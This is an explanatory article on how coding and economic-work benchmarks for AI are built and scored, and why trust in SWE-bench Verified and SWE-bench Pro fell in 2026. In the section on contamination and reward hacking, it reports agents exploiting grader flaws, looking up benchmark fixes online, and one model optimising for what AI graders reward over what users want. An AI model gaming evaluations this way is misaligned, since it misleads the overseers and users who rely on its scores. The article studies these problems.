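# How benchmarks of software and economic work shape beliefs about AI capability

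## What is a benchmark of practical work, and what does its score mean?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks of practical work take their tasks from what employers and clients pay people to do, such as repairing a fault in a program, preparing a price quotation for medical equipment or animating a pair of earbuds for a product page. The best known are SWE-bench (software repairs), GDPval (office tasks from 44 occupations) and the Remote Labor Index (freelance projects). Such benchmarks are a small part of the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Exam-style questions and invented exercises were far more common.

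### From task to score

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, is based on a bug report for Django, a free Python toolkit for building websites. Django's check on new usernames accepted a name that ended in an invisible line break. The AI system receives the text of the report and a copy of Django's code from before the repair. It has to change the code using only these, without seeing the tests used to grade the change, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

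A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators run it inside a scaffold (or harness), software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a request to search the code for the username check, and the scaffold runs the search and returns the result. The model then writes requests to open a file, edit a line and perhaps run the program. This continues until the model stops or reaches a limit on time, turns or money. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of an attempt) from the outcome (the state of affairs at the end). A travel agent program may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

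The grader, meaning whatever decides whether the task was done, usually checks the outcome. In the Django task, the grader is two groups of small test programs. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second group already passed on the old code and should still pass, to catch repairs that break something else. A task scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the average score over all tasks, so 400 successes out of 500 is 80%.

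Published pass rates normally refer to a single attempt at each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how much scores depend on this convention, using ten runs of each of several systems on all 500 tasks. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. The figure rose to 52.9% if one success in five attempts was enough, and fell to 15.5% if all five had to succeed. A programmer who can discard bad attempts might reasonably care about the 52.9%, and a company that lets an agent deal with customers unsupervised about the 15.5%.

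### Three kinds of grader

Software tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but when they err, they typically reject correct work that differs from what the test's author had in mind. OpenAI gives the example of a task on pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Such defects may distort systems' scores more than their ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. After repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points, while the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed.

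A test program can't determine whether a slide deck would satisfy a client, so some benchmarks rely on human experts to judge such work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave people from the relevant occupation the original request, its files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, and asked them to rank the work. The score is the win-or-tie rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a good part of any single verdict is one person's taste. Blinding was also imperfect, since some models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. It is also unclear how far judges think like a paying customer and how far they react to surface polish, a doubt that Brand and Burnham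 (2026) raise about this method in general in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*.

The cheaper alternative is an AI model that applies a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the valuation uses the 2024 tax rate". Its errors are typically systematic. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that AI judges are known to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own output, and that they tend to be lenient. The paper adds that a model's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria it grades at the same time. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), an AI grader matched human raters on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items, and in the most common mismatch it gave full credit for a criterion that the humans thought was half met.

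How serious this is seems to depend on the field and on how the rubric is written. On legal tasks, *LexRubric* (2026) reports 79% agreement between its AI grader and three legal experts. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of responses to computer break-ins, found a correlation of 0.96 with a human expert, and its AI graders were slightly stricter than the expert. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models as graders of research and coding work and concluded that "substantial noise remains" on fine-grained criteria. Good performance by an AI grader on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an AI grader will work well on another. Some evaluators also use AI models to compare AI output with human work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) did this on GDPval tasks, such as preparing a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour, and its three judge models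 agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of pairs.

### The score belongs to a whole system

A benchmark score is the result of a model running in a particular scaffold with particular allowances, though people attribute it to the model alone. The research group Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

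A score also depends on how long the model reasons before it acts. Many models have a setting for this, and higher settings gave better results on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues also raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points with a prompt that told the model to check its files and their layout. Reasoning settings can determine which model appears to lead. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on a widely read index at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals at the setting below. Systems with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases in which a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

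Even the computer an agent runs on affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, varying only memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher under the loosest resource limits than under the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory and processing power mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages.

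Safety filters can also affect a benchmark score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying weights, yet a table in R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 84.3 and Mythos 5 at 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5 scored lower because a filter sometimes interrupted it and passed the work to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that outside evaluators had to choose between counting a refusal as a failure and accepting the older model's answer.

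Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour for projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average, and some worked on Linux machines, where Photoshop does not run. Brand and Burnham suspected that these limits lowered the scores, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the organisers extended the time and installed more software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a rise from 4.2% to 15.8%, but the newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so the rise cannot be credited to the models alone.

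### Contamination, reward hacking and saturation

Other faults raise scores. One is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data. The Django username task is an example. In a test set up by OpenAI, Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's ID number and a request for its contents. It reproduced details of the bug report word for word, along with the exact fix. A model could therefore pass that task from memory instead of skill.

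Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the grader, without doing the task as intended. If a test checks that a function turns 12 into 144, a program that always returns 144 will pass. Epoch AI notes that agents with web access may also find the original dataset online, so evaluators have to keep lists of blocked sites up to date. Agents can exploit AI graders in subtler ways. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the known weaknesses of AI graders.

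A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument whose precision depends on where in its range the reading falls. Bathroom scales that stop at 120 kilograms, for example, cannot rank two people who both weigh more. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed saturated tasks in version 4.0. A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some of the remaining tasks are broken. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI began to ask whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures.

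### How much of a lead is luck

Suppose that a system passes 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%. A different 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool and asks how far the observed score is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. For tasks that count as 0 or 1, with pass rate p and n tasks, the standard error is

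√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here about 3.5 points, from 76.5% to 83.5%. With the same pass rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the interval would extend more than 8 points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks.

Now suppose the first system scores 81% and a second scores 79%. If each had attempted a different set of 500 tasks, the uncertainties in both scores would combine, and the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5 points. But both systems normally attempt the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise because neither can get an easier set. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't affect the difference. If both pass 360 tasks, both fail 60, the first alone passes 45 and the second alone passes 35, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points.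 These numbers are invented but close to what happens in practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is typically about as large as that of one model's own score. A lead of one or two points on 500 tasks may therefore still be noise.

Repeated runs narrow the margin further, because part of the error comes from the model, which can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, an older set of 164 programming problems, comparing results task by task and averaging over many runs reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Differences in hardware add further error, and Anthropic's engineers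 advise scepticism about any lead under 3 points until the setups are known to match. Only 16% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so few give readers the means to judge a small lead.

### From a set of tasks to a belief

The interval reflects only the random variation from sampling some tasks of this kind rather than others. Whether they are the right kind of task is a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, where the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Even with many more of these questions, a model's score would not predict how well it calculates with large numbers.

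The distance between the test and what it is meant to measure is greater for practical work. The Django task gives a complete description of one fault, whereas a programmer's job includes finding out which faults matter and what colleagues or customers want. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on benchmarks of economic work rise. But they argue that even very high scores would not mean AI could automate whole jobs, because the tasks are self-contained and the instructions complete. They expect people to delegate more and spend more of their time checking the results. An older case supports their caution. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had overtaken people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

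The scale also makes scores hard to interpret. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that scores can roughly rank models and mark milestones but are not units of progress, so a rise from 40% to 50% need not equal a rise from 80% to 90%. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Even if that view is too strong, a pass rate describes only how one system did on one set of tasks, but people use it to form beliefs about an ability, a job or an economy.

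## How did fixing GitHub issues become the standard test of AI coding?

From 2024 until early 2026, people usually judged how well an AI system could program by its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss its faults. Before 2024, researchers mostly relied on HumanEval, a set of short exercises from 2021.

### HumanEval and pass@k

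*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark alongside Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Descendants of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. One description asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12 (Python counts positions from zero). The function is then checked with small tests, an average of 7.7 per problem.

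Until then, researchers had mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did, so they graded code by running it. They also wrote every problem by hand, because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public projects already held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

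A model can give a different answer each time, so Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests. To estimate it, they generated n attempts per problem (usually 200), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no successful attempt. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

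Suppose that a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. Seven of the 10 attempts fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, which is the plain success rate. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues rejected a simpler method, which treats 0.30 as the true success rate and calculates 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, because it underestimates pass@k on average.

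The largest Codex model reached 28.8% at k = 1 and 46.8% at k = 10, while GPT-3, a general language model, solved none of the problems. The higher figure applies in practice only if someone can tell which of the ten attempts is right. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a programmer who accepts a suggestion from Copilot usually has no tests to run on it.

HumanEval stopped being a useful test within a few years. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists scores of 47.0% for code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, and 69.5% for Phind-CodeLlama, a model with openly available weights. The software vendor DemandSphere later reported scores of 82% to 97%. At 95%, a model fails only about eight problems, far too few to rank the leading models. The exercises were also very different from a programmer's job. Chen and colleagues had themselves compared some of them to simple interview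 questions, and solving all 164 would not have shown that a model could find a fault in somebody else's program.

### How a repaired bug becomes a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed *SWE-bench* to test that ability. John Yang recalled in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that he and Carlos Jimenez, then at Princeton, sketched the idea on a whiteboard in a day. The two students couldn't afford to have people write tests, as OpenAI had done for HumanEval, so they looked for tests that programmers had already written.

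GitHub has plenty of coding tasks that come with solutions and tests. An issue is a report of a fault or a request for a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers can merge into the official version. Programmers who fix a fault often add tests to the same pull request, to show that the fix works and to catch the fault if it returns. A benchmark can use the issue as the task, the programmer's fix as a reference answer, and the new tests as the grader.

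Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark in three stages:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. These include Django, the charting library matplotlib and the algebra program sympy.
2. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files.
3. They restored each project's code to its state before the repair and ran the new tests twice, once without the repair and once with it. A task survived only if at least one test changed from fail to pass and the software installed and ran without errors.

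They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function the original programmer had created for the fix, since nobody could guess its name. They evidently missed the pylint task with the unmentioned `get_annotation` function. The filtering left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

The issues average 195 words, the projects 438,000 lines of code, and the human repairs about 33 changed lines. The model sees comments under an issue only if people wrote them before work on the repair began, because later ones might reveal the answer. Besides the tests for the repair itself, a typical task has about 50 regression tests, which check that the parts that already worked still do.

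One task concerns a bug in Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. When a certain setting was on, Sphinx laid out a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark, found the right function, but its edit made the function behave as if the setting were always on. The edit failed a hidden test that ran the function with the setting off, though a reader skimming the change might well have accepted it.

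In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored highest, solving 1.96% of the tasks, while ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. The low scores were partly due to the setup, which Jimenez and colleagues described as a deliberately simple baseline. The models had no tools and could not run code. A keyword search selected the files they were shown, and in one configuration it missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When Claude 2 received the right files, its score rose to 4.8%.

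### Devin and the race that followed

SWE-bench came out in October 2023, but people "didn't really touch it too much", Yang said in Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap* (2025). In his account, that changed in March 2024, when the startup Cognition launched its AI agent Devin. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reported a SWE-bench score of 13.86%, up from a previous best of 1.96%.

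Researchers at Princeton soon had a free alternative, SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets models such as GPT-4 browse and edit a project. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels* reported that it scored 12.29%. Cognition had tested Devin on a random quarter of the tasks, roughly 570, which gives its score a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way. The two scores were therefore too close to show which system was better. By early August 2024, the best score on the full benchmark was 20%.

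Much of this early progress came from scaffolds. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) compares results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, 300 easier tasks from SWE-bench. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early setup that only retrieved files and 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR.

### How 2,294 tasks became 500

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, so a test that understated their abilities was a problem. Some tasks looked impossible. One was based on a report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored an option called `copy`. To pass the hidden test, the model's code had to give a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

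OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three judging each task independently. They rated from 0 to 3 how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task that got a 2 or 3 on either question. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other defects eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, probably including many usable ones, since one reviewer's objection was enough. From the roughly 540 left, OpenAI kept as many of the tasks estimated to take over an hour as it could, then picked others at random to reach 500. It released the set as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, together with the original SWE-bench team.

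GPT-4o's score in its best scaffold rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified had a smaller share of long tasks, which could explain some of the increase. But scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed unfair tasks as well as hard ones.

SWE-bench Verified was a cleaner test, but of a rather narrow kind of work. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the reviewers expected 39% of the repairs to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. They attribute the tasks' small size to how they were selected, because merged pull requests that also change the tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs, and the reviewers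 then removed tasks that were unclear without more context.

Scores on the new set rose quickly. The leading results below come from OpenAI, from Martinez and Franch's leaderboard study *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), and from the score list in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, which collects developers' own figures.

| Date | System | Score on Verified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in Agentless, the best of several open-source scaffolds | 33.2% | OpenAI |
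| June 2025 | Refact.ai | 74.4% | Martinez and Franch |
| August 2025 | EPAM's agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | Martinez and Franch |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | There's An AI For That |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, just short of the record | 80.8% | There's An AI For That |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 41 points in the first ten months and by 6.5 in the next eight. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, citing faulty tests and contamination, and advised other developers to do the same. Anthropic still reported a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 that April.

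The figures in the table are not strictly comparable. Some belong to products that combine a model with an elaborate scaffold, others to a model tested by its own developer. Developers also left out tasks that would not run on their machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. In the worst case, with the 23 missing tasks counted as failures, a score of 75% on 477 tasks would fall to about 72%. Epoch AI, which itself leaves out 16 tasks, calculated a difference of only 0.1 points for GPT-5 mini.

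### Why this benchmark and not another

Automatic grading, the most obvious reason for SWE-bench's success, was probably a requirement for a benchmark that so many groups would run, but it can't explain why they chose this one. Cognition wrote in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) that it chose SWE-bench because unit tests can definitively check work in real codebases, whereas HumanEval is limited to standalone functions. But HumanEval also had tests, as did several benchmarks that never became widely known outside their field. Yang himself says that SWE-bench's grading was nothing new in concept.

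The use of real code is a more plausible explanation. Yang considers closeness to real-world use a big selling point of SWE-bench. But researchers in automated program repair had already been working with real bugs for years. Their main benchmark was Defects4J, a collection of more than 800 faults from open-source Java libraries, first presented in 2014. It was popular with specialists, but AI companies did not adopt it as their standard test. Martinez and Franch (2025) note in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that Defects4J supplies the tests that expose the bug, while SWE-bench supplies a person's description of the problem, which is normally all a developer has when a report comes in. A written request is also the natural input for a language model, so the combination of real code and a request in ordinary English may have mattered more than real code alone.

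Another popular explanation is that the first scores were very low. In May 2024, when the top score was 12.5%, Konwinski (2024) praised SWE-bench in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests* for testing skills at which AI had not yet reached human level, and hoped that AI's failures would focus research. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Scores were lowest during the five months when few people used SWE-bench, and Yang remembers early comments that the task seemed impossible. Jimenez and colleagues worried that the difficulty would put developers off, and created the Lite set partly to encourage adoption.

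APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming exercises from 2021, also suggests that room for progress isn't enough to make a benchmark the standard. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory test problems in APPS at the first attempt and 0.02% of the competition problems. This left more room for progress than HumanEval did, yet Jimenez and colleagues still described HumanEval as the current standard two years later. Low scores do seem to have helped SWE-bench last. Its scores started near 2%, so it could be used to measure improvement for more than two years, though on successively different sets of tasks.

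A public leaderboard was unusual in program repair, according to Martinez and Franch. They counted 212 entries from 77 submitters on the Lite and Verified leaderboards by September 2025, and 58% of the submitters were companies. The rules made it easy for companies to take part by not requiring them to disclose how their systems worked. This was bad for science, because readers often could not tell what had produced a better score. The earliest entries came from universities, and other organisations joined only in May and June 2024, after Devin's launch. The leaderboard therefore did not start the competition, but it seems to have kept it going once companies had a reason to compete.

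Adoption by the large laboratories also affected which leaderboard people submitted to. Before OpenAI released Verified, most entries went to Lite. Within about three months of the release, the two leaderboards were the same size, and during 2025 activity on Lite almost stopped, while Verified grew to 133 entries. Verified had better tasks, so OpenAI's endorsement doesn't explain the whole shift. But the Verified score also became a standard figure in announcements of new models, as OpenAI later wrote. Leaving it out would have made a model harder to compare with its rivals, so developers now had a reason to report the score simply because others did.

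Coding tools also had paying customers. Contrary Research reports that Copilot had 400,000 subscribers in its first month on public sale, and that investors put $8.2 billion into companies building autonomous programming systems in 2024. Its profile of Cognition lists Devin's SWE-bench result next to much lower ones for GPT-4 and Claude 2. Sequoia Capital's *Factory’s Matan Grinberg and Eno Reyes Unleash the Droids on Software Development* presents the startup Factory's 19% as an impressive advance on the previous high of 14%. Because these pages come from investors, they are weak evidence of what the products could do, but they are good evidence that SWE-bench scores had become a selling point. Of the 212 leaderboard entries, 76 belonged to products the public could already use. The SWE-bench team now lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz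 among its supporters, so some of the organisations with most to gain from good scores also help to pay for the benchmark.

The order of events favours the commercial explanation. The benchmark already had tests, real code and low scores in October 2023, but it drew little attention until Cognition, which was selling a product called Devin, published a large jump in the score. This is only one case, so the reasons can't be fully separated. Devin might have attracted attention on any credible benchmark, but without an existing one, Cognition would have found it much harder to show that Devin was better than earlier systems.

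A later project by Yang suggests that a benchmark needs more than a good design and a well-known author to become a standard. In CodeClash, released in November 2025, AI models repeatedly improve their own programs, which compete against each other in tournaments. The format has no maximum score, so it is less prone to saturation than a fixed set of tasks. But Yang told Snorkel AI in June 2026 that CodeClash had not been picked up as much as ProgramBench, which his group had released only the month before. In ProgramBench, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Yang did not say why it was picked up more, but one reason may be that a tournament only shows which models beat which, whereas ProgramBench produces a percentage, and every leading model started at 0%.

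## Why did developers lose trust in the leading coding benchmarks?

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for two leading coding benchmarks. It stopped endorsing SWE-bench Verified in February and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but had retracted that recommendation by early July. On both benchmarks, OpenAI's reviewers found many tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the answers in training, and on SWE-bench Pro some agents looked up the fix.

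### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The February audit covered the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

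The tests were too strict in 49 of the 138 tasks (35.5%). One is the pylint task, in which a user asked that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, show the data types that programmers write into their code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention. If a solution gives the function another name, the import fails and Python runs none of the tests in the file, so even a good solution is marked as failing.

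Another 26 tasks (18.8%) had tests for behavior that the description didn't mention. One concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the algebra program sympy that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a using only remainders after division by p. The description covers one bug, in which the function leaves out x = 0, a solution whenever p divides a. But the original programmer had fixed three reported bugs at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

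The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them. Faulty tests can cause such trouble, so these tasks don't represent the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can be passed, but some may be weak enough to accept wrong solutions.

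Even 16.4% was enough to make the top scores hard to interpret. A model that failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged nearly or entirely impossible, but solved the other 418, would score 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. In April, Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, or 438 of the 500 tasks, so the model must have solved at least 20 of the 82. Either the reviewers were too pessimistic about some tasks, or the model had guessed or remembered details that the descriptions left out.

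### Answers in the training data

OpenAI had already seen signs that its own GPT-5.2 was relying on memory when it solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark, but its score would be the same either way.

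To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new detail the answers contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

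All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. In the most striking one, Gemini 3 Flash recited the Django username task and its fix from the ID alone. GPT-5.2 received part of the title of another Django report, about a login function that queries the database even when there is no username. It answered with the exact condition from the fix, `if username is None or password is None`. The title doesn't mention passwords, so the model had probably memorized the line. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early, where it could block some logins on sites that use an e-mail address as the username.

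The Claude example is weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, along with the code below it. The fix deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy's published code before the fix, and a model working on the task would be given them anyway. The answer is good evidence that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, but not that it had trained on the fix, since GPT-5's question had already revealed what the fix did.

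OpenAI showed convincingly that models had seen material from the benchmark. It is much less clear how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. It did find evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, because they had been exposed to details that the tests required but the description omitted. Contamination and faulty tests therefore made each other worse, since unfair tests favour models that have memorised the answer over those that have to work it out.

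### SWE-bench Pro and its rapid rise

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the benchmark as a more varied and difficult successor that resists contamination. It has 1,865 tasks, some of them from private code. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale AI hoped this would make AI companies hesitate to train on the code. OpenAI's contamination tests in February supported this choice. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

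The Center for AI Safety also adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard because models were approaching the limit of older tests, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified has only Python tasks.

When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score, 23.3%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Claude Opus 4.8 was at 69.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2%. The benchmark was meant to leave room for years of progress, but most of that room was gone in about eight months.

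The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, made with help from Claude. The tests for many tasks barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register on NodeBB, a program for running online forums, with only an invitation and no e-mail address, but both tests still supplied an e-mail address. The post suggested that Scale AI may have collected any change that touched a test file, even if the programmer had only adjusted an old test to keep it running.

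Another task had a test that required a wrong answer. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, a programmer had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The test checked whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and expected "false". The project later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test, so an agent that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

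SWE-bench Pro also adds a requirements section to each description that gives the model the names and other details the tests depend on. This was a sensible response to the `get_annotation` problem. But according to the post, these sections often went far beyond what the tests check, so the model received many instructions that had no effect on its score.

### The second audit

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro after mid-June 2026 and no later than 9 July, when the software vendor Hyrax commented on it. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then examined these in two ways:

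- AI agents with access to each project's code ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This method classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task, forming a judgement of their own before they looked at the filter's analysis. They classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The 445 tasks that passed the filter got no such review, so the real figure could be higher. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases where the agents had assigned a type of fault, which suggests that the exact estimate depends a good deal on who reviews the tasks.

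Some tasks had the familiar faults of strict tests and missing requirements, while others had misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two. A fourth type of fault, weak tests that let incomplete work pass, was not among OpenAI's February categories, probably because that audit examined only tasks that o3 often failed.

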